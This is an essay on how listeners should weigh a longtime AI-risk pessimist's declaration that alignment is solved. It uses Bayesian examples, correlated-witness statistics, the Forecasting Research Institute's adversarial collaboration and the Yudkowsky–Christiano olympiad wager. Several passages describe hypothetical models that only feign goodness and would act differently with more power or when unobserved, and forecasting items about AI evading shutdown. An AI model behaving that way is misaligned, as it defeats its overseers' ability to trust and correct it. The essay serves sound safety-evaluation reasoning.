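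Adapting to the real world usually improves people's judgement, but Alfour worried that adapting to a language model may make a person worse at judging it, because the model's statements are not direct observations of the world. He compared such a person to someone who spends 90% of their time on atheist forums. He also suspected that people draw out answers that fit their own psychology, and that those who get no answers they can make sense of give up. If so, the people with the most experience of language models are partly selected for how well the models suited them.

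Dalrymple agreed that users adapt to models, and thought models adapt to users even faster. He said he had deliberately let himself adapt more so that he could learn more from them. He also said he takes several precautions. He doubts both whether what a model tells him is true and whether the model in any sense believes it. He keeps several explanations in mind and looks for better ones. To choose between them, he gives the same conversation to different versions of a model, or to one version with different background instructions, and compares the replies. He thought that never crediting models with beliefs or preferences could also distort a person's thinking, because it leads to poor explanations of the models' behaviour.

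These are sensible habits, but Alfour doubted that they were enough. He had met many communists and libertarians who promised in good faith to change their minds if the evidence went against them. Clear evidence seldom arrives, he said, and meanwhile a person's habits determine which alternatives occur to them and how much weight they give each observation. He would have trusted Dalrymple's impressions more if they had been based on records of how models behaved in many realistic moral situations, or if people both men considered exceptionally moral had agreed with them.

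Dalrymple conceded that if he had cared only about his own epistemic integrity, he "would have stayed away from LLMs." But he thought that helping humanity through the arrival of superintelligence mattered more, and that he was unusually well suited to understanding the models. In late 2024 he had advised people not to investigate models in this way. He still thinks some people should refuse to engage with them, in case the models corrupt the thinking of those who do. He also wants some very moral and mentally healthy people to remain uninfluenced, so that humanity's eventual approval of the models' idea of goodness would be more legitimate.

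Abstaining from AI may be harder than it sounds, because a person who never opens a chatbot still talks to colleagues who use one all day, and reads conversations that enthusiasts have picked out. Before interviewing Dalrymple on The Cognitive Revolution about whether AI systems are becoming wise, the host had an AI model called Fable 5 draft questions, and the model later wrote the introduction. The programme disclosed this, but a listener who had avoided AI entirely would still have heard the case for trusting these systems partly in words written by one.

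### Why a convincing conversation proves so little

Imagine two models. One is good and would remain good if it became far more powerful. The other has learned that people like a model that sounds good, and would act quite differently with more power. Both could produce exactly the same conversations. If they do, a user who finds one of them wise and kind has learned nothing about which model it is, because both were equally likely to give that impression (a likelihood ratio of 1).

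Conversation can still expose a model that is openly bad or pretends clumsily. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is good, a 45% chance that it only seems good, and a 45% chance that it would reveal in conversation that it is bad. A long and convincing conversation rules out the last possibility and raises the chance that the model is good to 18%. Further conversation would not raise it any more, since both remaining kinds of model would keep passing. The reply that Dalrymple's evidence was real but weak fits this case well.

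An experienced user could easily miss this limit. Suppose 95% of good models seem good in every conversation, and so do 90% of models that are only pretending to be good. A hundred good conversations then have a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.06, the same as one conversation, and should raise the expert's confidence that the model is good from 10% to about 10.5%. An expert who treated them as a hundred independent tests would multiply the odds by more than 200 and end up 96% sure.

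A pessimist who declared alignment solved on such grounds would be almost as likely to do so if the model were only pretending to be good as if it were actually good, so a listener who started at 10% should stay near 10%. The declaration also wouldn't be a reason to think the model was pretending.

Telling the two models apart requires evidence that would differ between them, such as their internal workings or their behavior when they cannot detect that they are being observed. Dalrymple's comparisons between versions of a model help somewhat, because they can expose a pretender whose answers change from one version to the next. But a more capable pretender would probably be inconsistent less often, so an expert would learn less about each new model from the same two hours of conversation.

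## How many pessimists would have to agree, and what could they commit to in advance?

The worked example followed one pessimist picked in advance, but in practice people would hear from whichever pessimist declared alignment solved first.

### One convert among fifty

Suppose 50 longtime pessimists independently judge the same proposed solution, each with the worked example's detection rate of 30% and false-verdict rate of 1%. If alignment is not solved, the chance that at least one of them wrongly says "solved" is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With a false-verdict rate of 6%, roughly what a 5% chance of corruption produces, that chance rises to about 95%.

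If alignment is solved, about 15 of the 50 pessimists should say so. The chance that exactly one does is less than one in a million if alignment is solved, and about 31% if it is not. So if only one says so after all 50 have had time to judge, that is strong evidence that alignment is *not* solved.

Each pessimist who declares alignment solved multiplies the listener's odds that it is solved by 30. Each one who studies the work and refuses to declare it solved multiplies those odds by about 0.71, so about ten refusals cancel one declaration. The listener's estimate therefore depends on when they count. If five pessimists have finished studying the work and one is convinced, a listener who started at 10% should be at 45%. If ten have finished and still only one is convinced, the listener should be at 13%, and after twenty, below 1%. Pessimists who have not looked at the work do not count as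 refusals.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a similar problem, in which any one of several people can act alone and the one who does is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. The winner of an auction is likewise often the bidder who overvalued the item most, so sensible bidders offer less. A pessimist about to declare alignment solved could also ask why 49 well-informed colleagues had not done so, and wait for stronger evidence.

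The table shows where a listener who started at 10% would end up after all 50 had judged.

| Pessimists who say "solved" | False-verdict rate of 1% | False-verdict rate of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 4 | 1% | below 0.1% |
| 5 | 31% | below 0.1% |
| 6 | 95% | below 0.1% |
| 8 | above 99.9% | 5% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 77% |

These jumps are too sharp to trust. Two more pessimists changing their minds raises the listener's confidence from 1% to 95% only because the calculation treats each pessimist's judgment as independent evidence.

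### How fifty witnesses shrink to three

Longtime pessimists read the same forums, know each other and often rely on the same few experiments. If five of them declare alignment solved because of one paper, a mistake in that paper would make all five wrong. If four of the five were convinced mainly by the first, their declarations add little evidence to the first one. One verdict multiplies the odds by 30, and five would multiply them by 30⁵, or about 24 million, only if they were independent.

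A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much information overlapping witnesses provide:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of witnesses and r is the correlation between any two witnesses' errors. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 pessimists count as about 8 independent witnesses. With a correlation of 0.3 they count as about 3, and adding thousands more pessimists would barely increase that number. The formula strictly applies to averages of estimates, so it is only a guide for yes-or-no verdicts.

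Shared mistakes also limit how much agreement among pessimists can prove. Suppose that, if alignment is unsolved, there is a 2% chance of a result so misleading that pessimists react to it exactly as they would to a real solution. Then their verdicts can multiply the odds that alignment is solved by at most 50. A listener who started at 10% could not get above 85% from those verdicts, even if all 50 pessimists agreed.

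Shared stubbornness weakens the evidence from silence in the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that pessimists share a mistaken belief that would cut everyone's detection rate to 2%. If alignment were solved, it would then be fairly likely that only one pessimist converted, because that person might be the first to notice the mistake. One convert among 50 would lower the listener's confidence that alignment is solved only from 10% to about 6%. That is still evidence against a solution, but it falls far short of the near-certainty in the table.

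### What the dissenters say

All these figures depend on why people agree or refuse, so listeners need the dissenters' reasons as well as the number of converts. Suppose 20 pessimists say "solved" and 30 don't. If all 20 relied on the main experiment and one of the 30 shows that it was faulty, the 20 verdicts provide very little evidence that alignment is solved.

Other refusals matter less. Dissenters who doubt only that companies will use the method agree with the converts that it works. A dissenter who would reject any result provides no evidence by refusing. Watts, for example, rejected a temperature record he had promised to accept.

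The most useful dissenter has studied the work, can explain the converts' case accurately and can name a specific test that the method has not passed. Others can then run the test. If the method passes and the dissenter is persuaded, that conversion is stronger evidence than another from someone who read the same paper as everyone else. Listeners can gradually give less weight to the refusals of a dissenter who instead raises a new objection each time the method passes.

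### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find out what would bring those who disagree about AI risk closer to agreement (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Eleven were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and others who knew the field well. The other eleven were sceptical of AI risk, and nine of them were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests.

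They argued for eight weeks on an online forum and in one-to-one video calls, most of which had a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with even that small fall. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

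Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate. They differed more in their starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out once humans arrived.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives what each group said its median estimate of the risk of catastrophe would be if the event happened.

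| Event by 2030 | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say their own estimate has halved | 6% | 0.1% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about it agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% | 0.1% |
| A testing group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 1% |

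The five named researchers were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Their changing their minds was the most informative of the possible events by 2030 for the concerned group, when each event was weighted by its likelihood. The concerned group put the chance of this change at 20%. It would not have moved the sceptics at all. They cared more about whether other superforecasters changed their minds.

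If three researchers cut their estimates in half, the median participant in the concerned group would cut their own to about a quarter, which is oddly a larger proportional drop than the researchers' own. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably treating the researchers' change of mind as a sign that something important had happened, rather than simply following them, though the study could not separate the two. Either way, a pessimist who updates because Christiano and Soares have updated adds no independent evidence. If many pessimists are watching the same five people, those five could lead dozens of others to change their minds on the basis of one piece of evidence.

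Meeting the condition is also far short of declaring alignment solved. Someone could meet it by lowering their estimate of the chance of disaster from 90% to 45%, which is still almost as likely as not.

People may be poor judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet several had lowered their estimates during the project because of political attention to AI. They also changed their answers when they thought for longer. After about ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two deadly AI incidents, the second worse than the first, would raise their estimate to 37%. After about an hour, the median answer was 17%, below their starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

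According to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The events have until 2030 to occur. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 does not by itself settle the question about copying and shutdown, because the condition requires a testing group to conclude that models can do all three things outside the laboratory.

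Other disciplines have had similar results. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars who had worked with their opponents on joint studies. Few had abandoned their original theory, though many understood the dispute better. One said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". All 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so these collaborations may look more successful than they usually are.

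### What Yudkowsky has said would count against him

Longtime pessimists have always said they would relax on one condition, that someone solves alignment. Outsiders cannot check whether this condition has been met, because it doesn't specify what a solution would look like.

Yudkowsky has been more specific about his disagreement with Christiano over how AI will develop. Commenting on Christiano's 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he listed three events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended, someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and programmers of a certain ordinary skill level earning $10 million a year.

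Economists could check the first from published statistics, and probably the second too with some help from company accounts. The third depends on agreeing who counts as ordinary. But Christiano replied that he didn't expect many programmers to earn that much either, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on a model before the world had faced the danger from misaligned AI, so two of the three were poor tests of his view. He was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but the terms were awkward because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

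All three predictions concern the speed and shape of progress. An economy that doubled in four years would be encouraging, because it would suggest that AI was arriving gradually enough for people to react, but it would not show that anyone could control a system more capable than humans. These conditions are fairly specific, but they mostly don't address whether alignment is solved.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests a more relevant condition, a way to find out a finished model's goals by inspecting it, although they have not promised to accept that condition. Someone who claimed to have such a method could let independent testers take 20 models and toss a coin for each to decide whether to secretly train an unwanted goal into it. The claimant would then have to say which models had been given one. Someone guessing would get at least 19 right only about once in 50,000 attempts. Passing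 would still leave doubts, because planted goals might be easier to find than goals that develop by accident, and a much more capable model might hide its goals better. A pessimist could say in advance how much each doubt would matter after a pass.

### The mathematical olympiad wager

Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to state one disagreement in advance. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more, and they staked their reputations rather than money.

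Christiano also wrote down how he would react. If Yudkowsky won, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden leap in AI capability from 30% to about 50%. He thought Yudkowsky would deserve one "bit" of credit for giving the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would deserve only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

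AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, was simple but still caused confusion. Christiano explained there that people disagreed about whether the deadline was the end of 2025 or the start of that year's contest, because he and Yudkowsky had used both versions in conversation. One reader of Christiano's post thought the first announcement of a gold-level result did not yet meet the terms. Another later reported that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it.

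The wager worked well as a procedure. Two people who disagreed gave numbers and said what the result would mean to them, and the loser accepted it. But it provided almost no evidence about alignment. Yudkowsky's win was a reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but solving olympiad problems shows only that a system is capable, not that it would pursue the goals its makers intended. Christiano said beforehand that the wager mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that he and Yudkowsky had looked for cleaner disagreements on deeper questions without finding any.

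Even a long series of such wagers might not identify whom to trust about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%, so both groups were badly surprised when it won. But across all the questions, people who made better short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about existential risk than the others.

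### Writing down what would count

A pessimist who wants a future verdict to count as evidence could publish criteria now, defining "solved" and listing the results that would justify the claim and the failures that would rule it out. Others could then tell whether a later declaration reflected better evidence or a weaker definition.

Publishing the criteria has a serious drawback, because developers can train models to pass them. A test of honesty might end up measuring only how well a company had prepared for it. Pessimists could keep some test cases secret, but outsiders would have to trust whoever held them.

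The criteria may also turn out to be wrong. A former olympiad contestant pointed out under Christiano's post that a specialised program might solve five of the six types of problem set in 2015, so a gold medal that year would not have required much general ability. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study considered a language model that nobody could get to describe violence but that remained good at other tasks. The median concerned participant said this would lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 8%. Such control would be impressive, but the model could still seek power.

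Opponents can agree on poor criteria. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern only a side issue. Pessimists and developers could likewise settle on a test because both sides accept it, even though neither thinks it tests the hard part of alignment.

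A pessimist who discovers that an old criterion was bad should be free to change it, ideally before anyone knows the result. Keeping the old version public, with a dated explanation of the change, lets people tell whether the pessimist was correcting a mistake or making an excuse.

### Probabilities, job offers and reasons

Dated probabilities would show whether a pessimist's views changed gradually as results came in or suddenly, soon after changing jobs. They would be more useful with separate figures for whether a method exists, whether it works beyond human ability and whether companies will use it, because a single probability of "doom" combines all three.

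Such numbers can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* compares the problem to rolling a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six but could be as high as four in six. A pessimist in that position would do better to publish the range rather than a single number. Writing estimates down may also make people stubborn, as it did the students who guessed the number of peas in a bowl, so a public record could delay a justified change of mind.

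Disclosing jobs is useful only if it includes offers, shares, grants and serious conversations about future work. It should also cover income that depends on continued pessimism, such as donations and book sales. In the worked example, if disclosure convinced a listener that the chance of corruption was 1% and not 5%, a solved verdict would raise their belief that alignment is solved from 10% to 63%, instead of to 38%. Disclosure reduces privacy, and some people will not want colleagues to know that they considered leaving. Listeners may also dismiss a sound verdict because the disclosure names a developer.

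Publishing the reasons for a verdict matters more, because other people can then check the evidence without relying on the pessimist's character. But some of the evidence may belong to a developer, and some may be dangerous to release, such as a detailed account of how a model evaded its controls. A pessimist could show that material to a few outside researchers under a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else would have to trust those researchers, but that is better than trusting one person.

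### Review by people who have not moved

Pessimists who are still unconvinced are the natural reviewers, since they know the usual objections and don't want a weak solution to succeed. Suppose a listener is 38% confident that alignment is solved after someone with a 5% chance of corruption declares it solved. Three unconvinced pessimists then examine the evidence separately. Each has a 40% chance of finding a fatal flaw if alignment is not solved, and a 5% chance of wrongly claiming one if it is. If none of them reports a flaw, the listener's confidence should rise to about 71%, almost as high as if the first pessimist had been certain to be free of corruption. If exactly one does, it should fall to about 16%. These figures are invented too, and three reviewers who shared a blind spot would add less.

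This kind of review takes a lot of work. Most of the scholars Isch and colleagues questioned found working with opponents harder than ordinary research, partly because they had to argue over every choice of method. Reviewers would need months of access to models and probably a salary, but being paid by the developer would create the problem the review was meant to solve.

The choice of reviewers can also bias the result. If 20 of 50 pessimists have already converted, the remaining 30 include everyone who could never be convinced, so a panel drawn from them may reject a real solution. A developer that picks its own panel could keep replacing reviewers until three approve. Pessimists could avoid both problems by naming the reviewers before there is anything to review and agreeing that each will publish a conclusion, whatever it is.
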